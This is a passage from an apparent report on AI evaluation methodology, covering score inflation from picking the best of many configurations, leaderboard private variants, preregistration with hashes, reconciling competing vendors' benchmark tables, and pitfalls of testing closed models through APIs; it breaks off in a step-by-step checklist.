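Suppose an evaluator runs one model on GPQA Diamond in ten equally good configurations. The model's true accuracy is 77% in each, and each score has a standard error of 3 points. The ten scores differ only by chance, and the evaluator publishes the highest. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score will be about 77 + 1.54 × 3, or 81.6%, which is 4.6 points too high.

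In practice the scores aren't independent, because every configuration uses the same questions. An unusually easy set of questions raises all ten scores together, which has no effect on which one wins. Only the luck that belongs to a single configuration gets selected. If r is the correlation between the errors of any two configurations, then

expected inflation = c × standard error × √(1 − r)

where c depends on the number of configurations and is 1.54 for ten. With a standard error of 3 points, the inflation in points is:

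| Configurations tried | Independent (r = 0) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 3.0 |

Most of the inflation in reported accuracy comes from the first few configurations tried. Trying ten configurations with a correlation of 0.8 still adds about 2 points, which is more than many of the leads that developers announce.

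The top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high even if every team submits one honest result, because the entry that comes first is likely to have benefited from luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this excess by repeatedly ranking the models on smaller samples of a benchmark's tasks and measuring how far each winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled the excess down to the size of the full benchmark. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, where two models tied for first at 79.2%, it was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

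Automated search makes the problem worse, because a program can try far more candidates than a person would. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied loops that generate candidates, score them and keep the winners. After 19 generations, the gain measured on the selection questions was too high by an average of 10.8 points with 16 questions, 6.1 with 64 and 1.8 with 256.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

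The best-known dispute over this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public site that rates models by having users vote for the better of two anonymous models' replies. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that developers could test several unreleased variants at once and publish only the rating of the one they released. Between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs.

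To measure the advantage, the team entered two identical copies of one model. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site.)

LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the ratings of the identical copies have overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit ordinary noise by publishing the better of two ratings. If the reported margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and the better of two identical copies will be rated about 6 points too high on average. The best of 27 copies would be rated about 22 points too high on average.

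LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. More votes mean less noise, so the two figures are compatible. Singh and colleagues' simulation is weaker evidence than their experiment. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place but about 50 points for 20 variants in another, and the result depends heavily on how much the simulated variants differ.

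*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the site, usefully distinguishes picking a variant that is really better from picking one that was lucky. Only a lucky pick makes the rating wrong, and one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. But a developer with 27 tries can also find the variant that best suits this site's voters, which a rival with one try can't do, so the comparison partly measures how many tries each developer had.

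The better variant also has to be the one people can use. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its listed Llama 4 model was customised for human preference, and said it was changing its own rules as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every private score permanently and to cap the number of variants, for instance at three per developer at a time. The site adopted neither. Under the policy that Arena, as the site is now called, published in April 2026, developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant. Three other rules have changed or become explicit:

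- A rating based on votes from before a model's release is marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.
- A developer who wants a rating listed before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.
- Once the test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and the site publishes the score.

New votes are a good way to correct for luck, because they didn't affect which variant was chosen. The policy doesn't specify whether the site then discards the old votes. If it pooled them with an equal number of new ones, about half of the inflation would remain.

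### What a registration contains

A registration has to settle every choice that could change the score. For a comparison of two models on GPQA Diamond, it might read as follows:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Does Model A answer a larger share of GPQA Diamond correctly than Model B? |
| Model version | The dated identifier of each model, its reasoning setting, the service used and the dates of access |
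| Items | All 198 questions, from a named version of the dataset |
| Prompts | The full text, including any system prompt, and the order of the options |
| Harness version | The package and version, temperature, length limit, time-out and number of retries |
| Extractor | The code, or the judge model's version and prompt |
| Scoring rule | One mark for a right answer, none for a wrong or unreadable one |
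| Exclusions | Only questions on which a service still fails after two retries, dropped for both models |
| Number of runs | Eight per question for each model |
| Analysis | The paired difference with a 95% interval; A leads only if the whole interval is above zero |
| Stopping rule | Stop after eight runs, whatever the results so far |

The stopping rule is easy to forget. If two models are equally good and an evaluator checks for a significant lead after each of five equal batches of results, stopping as soon as one appears, the chance of announcing a false lead rises from 5% with a single check to about 14%.

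Researchers usually don't name models carefully enough. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the model's exact dated version, the version of the service, and the date of access. Benchmark makers can register their plans too. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template, asks whether, before building an evaluation, its designers publicly registered what it would measure and how they would choose its tasks.

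### Dates, hashes and deviations

A registered plan is useful only if outsiders can check that nobody edited it later. The usual tool is a file hash, a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash under the common SHA-256 method. Anyone who has the published hash can therefore confirm that a copy of the plan is the original. An evaluator whose plan contains secret test questions can publish the hash immediately and the plan later.

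A hash can't prove when someone wrote a file, so the date has to come from a party the evaluator doesn't control, such as the registries OSF and AsPredicted. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the time of its freeze to the second and a SHA-256 hash, but states that the time is recorded only in a private repository. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) likewise calls its predictions pre-registered based on local records. Both papers disclose this, but readers still can't verify the dates themselves.

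Automatic checks can protect the plan against unnoticed edits within a project. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, put the prompts, pass criteria and marking scripts in one file, wrote the file's hash in its header, and tagged that version in the project's history. Software recomputed the hash at every later change to the project and rejected the change if the hashes didn't match. To correct a flaw, Zhang had to issue a new version under a new tag and leave the old one in place. The test program also stopped if the model name returned by a service differed from the registered name.

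Evaluators sometimes need to change a plan, which is acceptable if readers can see the change. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of omissions in medical advice, clearly lists its changes in a table with the registered procedure, the procedure as run and the difference. For example, the registered procedure had no system prompt, but the researchers used a generic one, and they ran GPT-5.2 at its default temperature instead of the planned one. A good entry also gives the date of the change, the reason, and whether the evaluator had already seen any results. If only the extraction or scoring changed, the evaluator can publish the score under both the old and new rules.

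### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

In medicine or psychology, registering a study plan works because the data don't exist yet. This protection is weaker for language models because anyone can query a released model privately as often as they like, find the configuration that gives the desired result, and then register it.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way around this. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. The rule must be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether a new release qualifies. It can set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and should cover what happens if a developer starts a new model family or the model gives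 too many unreadable replies.

The proposal is aimed at studies that use a model to label data. Thomas and colleagues tested it on two tasks in which there was no effect to find:

- A model labelled 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. The reviews predate public language models, so the true share of AI text should be 0%. A result of 3% or more counted as manipulated.
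- A model compared 100 people's food diaries for two consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. The second day is lower about half the time. A result of 53% or more for the second day counted as manipulated.

They ran 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 11 configurations, which varied the wording, the sampling settings and the number of items per prompt. Whenever a configuration gave a manipulated result on one model, they checked whether it also did on the next model released. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 13% of the reviews as AI-written when it received them in batches of ten, but the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled none with the same prompt.

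| Task | Manipulated results | Blocked on the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the plan on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven configurations that had given manipulated results on the previous model, GPT 5.4, six did not do so on Grok 4.20.

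The published results help explain these rates. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable results (24%) crossed the threshold. Of the configurations that crossed it on one model, 27% also crossed it on the next, so success on the current model gave a dishonest researcher almost no advantage on the next one. Many of the manipulated results were probably luck, since the task used 100 diaries and the threshold was only 3 points above the true value. In the review task, 12% of all results crossed the threshold, but 26% of the configurations that crossed it on one model did so again on the next. This suggests that some configurations bias several models in the same direction. Fixing the choices in advance would not stop a researcher from using a deliberately slanted prompt that works on every model.

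Thomas and colleagues tried to defeat the protocol in other ways. When the researcher always registered the configuration with the most extreme result, or the one that had succeeded most often in the past, it still blocked at least 60%. With models from only one provider, it blocked at least half, though some of those groups were very small. To check that the protocol wouldn't block real findings, they resampled the diaries to create true effects of known size. The next model detected these effects about as often as a repeat with the same model did.

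Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not be enough. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a manipulated result in at least one configuration, so a researcher searching freely could have found it. A researcher could also register many plans and reveal only the one that worked. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and OSF eventually makes registrations public, but neither measure fully prevents this. The protocol also delays the evaluation. The median wait for the next model was about ten days for someone who registered on a random day of the study period.

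The protocol suits claims that should hold for models in general, such as "this prompt improves accuracy" or "language models can label these reviews". It can't help with a claim about one named model, where the equivalent safeguard is a set of questions the evaluator hasn't yet used, or new votes, as on Arena.

### Registering in stages

Other proposals focus on planning. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues point out that a developer can report only flattering benchmarks, comparisons or metrics, and that the documents published with leading models rarely explain why the developer chose those benchmarks or whether there were others. Their protocol has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. According to the project's summary, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, the evaluator registers the plan at the end of the third phase, before any pilot tests. The evaluator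 may revise the plan after the pilots, but documents each change and explains all deviations in the final report. Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six cases, including a choice between two face recognition systems, but they don't measure whether it reduces selective reporting.

In predictive modelling, researchers train a model on one part of a dataset and test it on another. They can't sensibly fix every detail at the start, because finding a good method is part of the work. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman et al., 2023) therefore splits the pre-registration form into two parts. Researchers register the problem, data, metrics and comparison baselines before training. They then register the finished method after training, but before opening the test data.

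Six doctoral students tried the form on a task of predicting teenage depression. Jessica Hullman, one of Hofman's co-authors, reports that several needed reminders to be specific about metrics. The researchers had just explained the purpose of registration to the students, but three said, when asked, that they would have responded to a disappointing test score with steps such as adjusting the model and reusing the test data, which could invalidate the result.

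### When the plan fixes a bad measure

Registering a plan commits an evaluator to it, even if the plan is poor. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) planned to study whether a judge model could tell from part of a worked solution if the answer would be right. They registered tests that the judge had to pass first, and it failed, so the main study never began. One test required a correlation of at least 0.90 between the judge's repeated rankings of the same solutions, and the result was 0.40. Another required the judge to return exactly the same ranking for at least 99% of 100 identical requests sent a day later, and it did so for 78%.

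The registration prevented a misleading report. On the same 100 repeats, the judge's first choice stayed the same 95% of the time, and the order of any two items stayed the same 98.6% of the time. Someone choosing the measure after the run could have used either figure to claim that the judge was nearly stable.

But the tests were also badly designed. In about 84% of the tasks in the first study, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, so there was usually no real difference to rank. Zhu and Zhang had set both thresholds without measuring what such a judge could achieve. They made 52,988 request attempts in all, and estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the calls would have shown that neither threshold could be met. They advise running a pilot, simulating how often a good and a bad instrument would pass the test, and only then fixing the threshold.

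However, pilots are also the easiest way to cheat. An evaluator can try ten configurations in a pilot, register the winner and run it again. Repeating a run on the same questions doesn't remove the luck of which questions were chosen, so a configuration that happened to suit these 198 questions will suit them again. The pilot should therefore use different questions from the main run, and the registration should list every configuration tried in the pilot.

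### Does registration reduce selective reporting?

Most of the evidence comes from other fields. *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, a PLOS Blogs account of a Royal Society workshop, summarises several studies, including one in economics by Brodeur and colleagues. They looked for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. Registered trials showed as many signs as unregistered ones, but trials with a full analysis plan seemed to show fewer.

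In psychology, Claesen and colleagues examined the first 27 studies to receive one journal's registration badge. Only three had either kept to the plan or disclosed every deviation. Fourteen reported analyses that weren't in the plan, and only three of those disclosed that the analyses were unplanned. Some of the deviations were minor or debatable. Van den Akker and colleagues add that researchers who choose to register may differ from those who don't, so a difference in results between the two groups isn't necessarily due to registration.

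Medicine has had the most success in exposing unpublished findings. Almost every clinical trial is registered, so outsiders can see which planned trials never had their findings published. Registration is still rare in AI evaluation, so outsiders can infer little from the absence of a registered result.

Together, the studies support writing detailed plans and having somebody check the final report against them. They give little support to treating registration alone as a sign of quality. A plan containing only a line such as "we will evaluate the model on GPQA Diamond" would leave open nearly all the choices in this report.

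Evaluators can still run unplanned analyses after registering a plan, though a common objection is that registration discourages exploration. Exploration matters because much of what evaluators know about faulty extractors and stop sequences came from people who investigated odd scores, and they couldn't have planned those discoveries. With a registration, readers can see which results the evaluator predicted and which turned up later and need a fresh test.

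### One registered configuration or all of them

An evaluator can also avoid selective reporting by publishing the results for every configuration tried. This shows how much the accuracy depends on the settings. A single registered run can't show that, and its configuration might be unlucky or atypical.

When an evaluator claims to have published every configuration, readers can't tell whether the ten they see were the only ten run. Thomas and colleagues make a similar criticism of robustness checks, since the researcher chooses which checks to run and report. Publishing every configuration works best when the evaluator first registers the whole grid, as Li and colleagues did by freezing theirs in advance. The headline score should be the average across the grid or the score of one configuration named beforehand, because picking the best score inflates the result just as much when the grid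 is registered.

An evaluator who wants to find the best configuration and report how well it works can choose it on some questions and score it on others. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fixes a shortlist of tuned prompts, then repeatedly splits a separate set of questions, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them. In the paper's tests on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had helped. A single split makes the result less precise because fewer questions are scored. For example, scoring on half of GPQA Diamond raises the standard error from 3 points to 4.2.

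The choice between these options usually depends on how much computation each run takes. Running a grid of 48 configurations is practical for short multiple-choice questions, and the evaluator should publish the whole grid. For agents, where one run can take hours, it is more realistic to register a single configuration and repeat it once without changes.

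## Reading a comparison table built from several sources

A registered plan fixes the choices of one evaluator. The comparison table in a model announcement usually mixes the choices of several, because developers test their own model and copy many of their rivals' scores from company reports and public leaderboards. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all made major model announcements, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, put the four companies' tables side by side. All four companies published a score on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks:

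| Model | DeepSWE score | Origin of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | Meta's own run at its "max" reasoning setting |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | OpenAI's best score at any reasoning setting |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | Google's launch table |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | Anthropic's average over five trials |

These four scores come from separate runs under different conditions, so their order is not a reliable ranking. Muse Spark leads GPT-6 Astra by 1.3 points, or about one and a half tasks, while a single run on 113 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points. Even the 8-point gap between first and last place is weak evidence that the models differ on programming tasks in general. To be statistically significant, the gap would have to exceed about 12 points with one run each, or about 9 points with five runs each if the tasks vary in difficulty as in Miller's example.

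The top score also came from a setting, max, that customers couldn't use at the time. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* (2026) reports that Meta was holding it back for extra safety testing, and IntuitionLabs notes that it has since become available. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4, but It Is Still Missing* (2026) reports that the result was missing from DeepSWE's public leaderboard two days after the launch.

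Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 offers a reason for the low score. DeepSWE's hidden tests often fit only one reference solution, and the model failed some of them by doing more than the task required, such as checking inputs. This explanation is plausible, given the faults in SWE-bench's tests. But Anthropic does not say how many tasks were affected, and rival models may have lost marks in the same way.

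### One model with several scores

A quick test of whether two tables are comparable is to find a model that appears in both. Claude Opus 5 was already on the market, so several companies listed it as a rival:

| Benchmark | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | not listed | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, every checkpoint met | 39.6% | not listed | 31.4% |
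| AutomationBench | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 59.8% | 56.4% | not listed |

On DeepSWE, Meta lists Opus 5 at 74.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0%, which match OpenAI's figures of 73.7% and 72.7% rounded to whole numbers. Marie reports that Meta took its rivals' scores from the public leaderboard, so both tables probably show the same runs.

AutomationBench, which tests office workflows, has the largest gap. Anthropic's 26.9% for Opus 5 comes from the benchmark's leaderboard, where the tasks are private and an agent passes a task only by meeting every requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol also scores much higher in Meta's table, at 46.7% against 19.6% in Anthropic's. The two companies therefore probably used different tests or scoring, since a fault specific to Opus 5 can't explain a gap that appears for both models.

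Partial credit could easily produce a difference of this size. On a legal benchmark in the same system card, Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the criteria but passed 19.1% of the tasks, because passing a task required meeting every criterion. An easier set of tasks or a different scaffold could also raise the scores. Meta doesn't state the task set or the scoring rule beside its 50.3%, so the cause is unconfirmed.

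Much more of the explanation is public for OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer through its screen. Anthropic used the August 2026 release of the tasks, with the benchmark authors' later fixes and its own to task set-up and grading. It warned that the results aren't directly comparable with those on earlier releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement uses a subset that works without internet access, with Claude scores that the benchmark's authors reproduced. OpenAI says in a footnote that it avoided Anthropic's modified tasks and grading.

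Meta's 68.3% has no such explanation. The scoring rule isn't the cause, because Meta reports both the partial and the strict score, and each is 7 to 8 points below Anthropic's. An older task release is a likely reason, but a separate run in another scaffold would also fit the figures.

The shared model also helps a reader compare two models that never appear in the same table. GPT-6 Astra is probably stronger than Muse Spark 1.3 on the kind of work AutomationBench tests, although its reported score is about 8 points lower (41.4% in OpenAI's table, against 49.6% in Meta's). Both tables include Opus 5, and Astra scores 14.5 points above it in OpenAI's table, while Muse Spark scores 0.7 points below it in Meta's. The size of Astra's lead over Muse Spark is unknown, because a point in one table may not equal a point in the other.

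### Differences that only the footnotes reveal

HealthBench Professional uses a judge model to mark answers to clinical questions. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and reported 62.1% for Fable 5.1 after adjusting for length. OpenAI tested the same model with GPT-5.4 as the judge and reported 58.1%. The change of judge, the new runs and OpenAI's use of unclipped scores may each explain part of the 4-point difference. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra scores 63.4%, which is 5.3 points above OpenAI's figure for Fable 5.1 but only 1.3 points above Anthropic's. OpenAI's figures are the better basis for comparing the two models because OpenAI applied the same procedure to both, though a judge from OpenAI might favour the style of OpenAI's models.

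In FrontierCode, a set of programming tasks, a patch fails if it changes files outside the task. OpenAI ran Astra with an instruction to avoid unrelated changes, similar to one in its Codex product, and reported 64.5% on the larger version of the test. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 made fewer such changes when told to be brief, but the score it published, 63.6%, comes from a run without that instruction. OpenAI's choice is reasonable for estimating what Codex users get, but only Astra had a relevant instruction in the runs behind its 0.9-point lead.

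A score listed under one model's name may also include another model's answers. When Fable 5.1's safety filters block a request, an older Claude model may answer in its place. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with this fallback, and 79.0% if every task that used it counts as a failure. On SRE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, 74% of the tasks used the fallback, and counting them as failures lowers the score from 22.9% to 10.7%. The higher figures describe the service a customer would get with the fallback switched on. The lower ones are closer to what Fable 5.1 does alone, though they count its refusals as failures.

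### Meta's April 2026 methodology

Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, written for an earlier model, is an example of good disclosure. It covers each benchmark separately and lists the judge models, numbers of attempts, tools, processors and memory. With that much detail, a reader can see where the comparison is still uneven.

For most benchmarks, Meta gave each rival model the higher of its published score and its score in Meta's own test. This slightly favours the rivals, so a lead over them is stronger evidence than a lead over the average of the two scores. For coding and agent benchmarks, Meta used the rivals' published scores and ran its own tests only where there were none. The scores from its own tests may be too low because, as Meta acknowledges, its tools and prompts may not suit other companies' models.

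**Attempts.** Meta averaged scores over 15 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Verified (10 for Grok 4.2), and over four on SWE-Bench Pro and GPQA Diamond. These averages are comparable with single-attempt scores, but Meta's pass@5 results on ZeroBench and pass@2 results on ARC-AGI-2 are not.

Meta repaired the tests for five of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Three had tests that even the reference solution failed, which Google had also repaired for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two needed internet access. The repairs were justified, but a rival's published score may come from the unrepaired tests. Five problems can change a score by at most one percentage point, so the repairs matter only when one model leads another by about that much or less.

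Four OpenAI models served as judges on different benchmarks. Meta followed each benchmark's official procedure on Humanity's Last Exam, HealthBench and SimpleVQA, which is a good reason to use different judges. Two scores in the same row can still come from different judges if Meta graded one model's answers itself but copied the other model's score.

Meta also left out Grok 4.2's result on ScreenSpot Pro, where models locate items on a screen, because it suspected that the model used a different coordinate system. Publishing the low score would have misled readers, and if the cell had been left blank without a reason, they would have had to guess why.

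### When copying a score is sound

Marie argues that quoting a published result is acceptable, and that it can be better than testing a rival in an unfamiliar or badly tuned set-up. The practice is common. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* methodology uses other companies' published figures by default and fills the gaps with its own tests. The practice does harm when a new model gets a fresh run with the newest scaffold and a search for the best settings, while its rivals keep older scores from runs at lower effort.

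A copied score is sound if the new model ran on the same tasks with the same scoring, at a comparable effort, and the table names the source. The developer can also check its own set-up against the source, as Anthropic did on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 command-line tasks. Anthropic's own runs gave 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5, compared with 51.8% and 44.5% on the public leaderboard. Because the two set-ups roughly agreed on both models, Anthropic could reasonably take GPT-5.6 Sol's 37.3% from the leaderboard.

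Sometimes the developer can explain a difference that the check finds. On Toolathlon, a test of tool use, Anthropic's scores for two older Claude models were more than three points above the leaderboard's. Anthropic traced the gap to runs in which the leaderboard's software had produced no output, which the leaderboard counted as failures. There were 8 such runs out of 324 for one model and 11 out of 324 for the other.

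The OSWorld row shows how copying a score can make a comparison unfair. According to Marie, Google took Opus 5's 75.4% from Anthropic's announcement. That score is for Anthropic's modified version of the tasks, so the comparison is fair only if Google tested Gemini on the same version. One row can also combine scores copied from several sources. In OpenAI's row for Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific tasks, Fable 5.1's 52.6% matches Anthropic's own run of ten trials per task, while the scores for Opus 5 and Fable 5 match a leaderboard based on three trials per task.

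### How common the problem is

*Evaluation Cards* combines about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It checks whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric comes with the basic settings needed to repeat the test. These include the temperature and length limit, and agent tests also require the harness, plan and limits. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of 50,461 combinations. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with scores published by both the developer and an outside group, the outside groups reported 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers reported 0.0%.

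These figures describe what the database contains, so a setting that a developer mentions only in a PDF, as Meta does, may count as missing. A reader who searches may therefore find more settings than the percentages suggest, but software that compares results automatically won't.

Readers can rarely check one source against another, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same metric (51.9%), their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. The rate was 7.2% across all pairs with more than one reporting party, so the higher figure shouldn't be applied to published scores in general.

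The threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a benchmark the size of DeepSWE, two single runs of the same model in the same set-up would differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time, if the tasks vary in difficulty as in Miller's example. Some of the 94 disagreements are probably noise, and the study doesn't separate these from disagreements caused by differences in method.

A shared format for results would make the remaining differences easier to trace. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes such a format, along with software that converts results from common harnesses and leaderboards into it and a public database that covers 22,235 models. *Evaluation Cards* takes its results from this project. The format can also store the output for each question, which would allow paired comparisons that can't be made from two published percentages.

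### Checking a row

For each score in a row, a reader should look for eight things:

1. **Benchmark version.** Check the release, the subset and any repairs, and whether the score gives partial credit.
2. **Who ran it.** Trace copied scores to the original run. Two tables with the same figure may contain only one measurement.
3. **Scaffold.** Note its name and version, any special instructions and any fallback model.
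4. **Effort setting.** Check whether the developer fixed the setting or picked the best of several, and whether customers can use it.
5. **Attempts.** Separate an average over several attempts from a score that counts any success.
6. **Judge.** Look for the same judge across the row. The makers of DRACO, a research benchmark, found that changing the judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems, as Anthropic notes.
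7. **Date.** Save a copy of the table, because companies revise them. Vellum, a software company, quoted 57.7% for Astra and 42.0% for Fable 5 from OpenAI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 row, which now has 57.9% and 44.5%.
8. **Interval.** If there is none, estimate it from the number of tasks.

Applied to three scores in that Terminal-Bench 4.0 row, the checks give:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
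|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 57.9% | 55.8% | 37.3% |
| Version | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Who ran it | OpenAI | Anthropic | Public leaderboard |
| Scaffold | Not stated | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
| Effort | Best of any setting | Maximum | Maximum |
| Attempts per task | Not stated | 15 | Not stated |
| Judge | Automatic tests | Automatic tests | Automatic tests |
| Date | September, later revised | 1 September | By 1 September |
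| Standard error | Not stated | About 1.6 points | Not stated |

Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is 2.1 points, or between one and two tasks. If OpenAI also ran 15 attempts per task, the lead has a standard error of about 2.2 points by Anthropic's method, so it could easily be due to chance. That method seems to count all 990 attempts as separate questions, because the simple formula then gives exactly Anthropic's standard error of 1.6 points. For a claim about command-line work in general, the sample is the 66 tasks, so the standard error of each score is probably 4 points or more.

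The order of the top two also depends on which version of Anthropic's model is in the table. Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but fewer safeguards, scored 60.9%, higher than Astra. Fable is the right entry for most buyers because only approved customers can use Mythos directly. But readers can't tell from the row which company has the more capable model.

The leads over GPT-5.6 Sol are much more secure, at 18.5 points for Fable 5.1 and 20.6 for Astra. Even if each score came from a single attempt per task, the standard error of each lead would be about 8.5 points, and both would still be statistically significant. The row therefore supports the claim that Astra and Fable 5.1, in the set-ups their developers chose, solve more of this kind of task than GPT-5.6 Sol does in Codex CLI, but it doesn't support ranking Astra and Fable 5.1 against each other.

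## Testing a closed model through its public interface

A reader who doubts a figure in a comparison table can often pay to run the model and check. Most closed models are on sale through an API, an interface that lets a program send prompts to a company's servers and receive replies. With an account and a harness, an outsider can rerun a benchmark, vary the prompt and measure the spread between runs. Much of what affects the score stays out of view, however:

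| Hidden from the customer | Why it matters for a score |
|---|---|
| Weights | Nobody outside can confirm which model wrote a reply, or keep a copy to test later |
| Training data | The model may have seen the questions and answers |
| Added instructions and filters | The service can change or block replies |
| Routing | Another model may answer some requests, as with Claude Fable 5.1's fallback |
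| Updates | The same name can refer to a different model next month |
| Token probabilities (often) | Some scoring methods need them |

Berriche and colleagues had to leave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of their comparison between written answers and token probabilities because they couldn't get the probabilities for these two models. Outsiders therefore can't find out whether the choice of method would change the two models' scores as much as it changed Gemma-4's.

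### One model, several interfaces and hosts

Many providers copy the format of OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, so one piece of code works with nearly all of them, but using this format can lower a model's score. Epoch AI cites two developers' reports. OpenAI found improvements of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer Responses API. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service conversations, between its own interface and the standard one. The newer interfaces can give a model its earlier reasoning at the next step, which probably explains part of the gain on long tasks. Both companies have an interest in promoting their own interfaces, and their figures don't predict the effect on other models.

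The company running the servers also affects a model's measured accuracy. Open-weight models provide the best evidence, because many hosts serve the same weights. Epoch AI tested several such models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, with four runs each. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one of them, GLM-4.6, scored about 80% at the best hosts and below 40% at the worst.

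Failed requests account for part of those low scores. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty replies or cut replies off before the advertised length limit. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed. That rule is reasonable for comparing hosts but would understate the model's ability, and Epoch AI normally resolves all errors before it publishes a model's score. It also found that hosts served new models worse than established ones, so tests run just after a release are the least dependable.

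Other faults produce no error message. Amazon's service didn't receive the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss-120b when requests came through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many hosts. The model therefore performed the same at all three effort levels.

Artificial Analysis had met a similar fault in August 2025, when it ran gpt-oss-120b 32 times per host on a mathematics competition. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, records the median scores before and after some hosts made repairs:

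| Host | First results | By 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Fireworks and four others | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |

Azure had been running old software that ignored the effort setting and ran every request at medium. A customer who tested the model there in early August would have underestimated it by 13 points and received no error message.

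*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 endpoints (addresses at which a host serves a model) for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Ten of them used heavily compressed weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. The study didn't measure accuracy at these endpoints, but an evaluator who sets the temperature to zero needs to know whether the host applies that setting.

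### How to run the test

The following steps deal with most of these problems:

1. **Pin the version.** Use the model's dated identifier, because a general name may start pointing to a newer model, and record the time of the run. The dated identifier doesn't fix the serving software, filters or hidden instructions.
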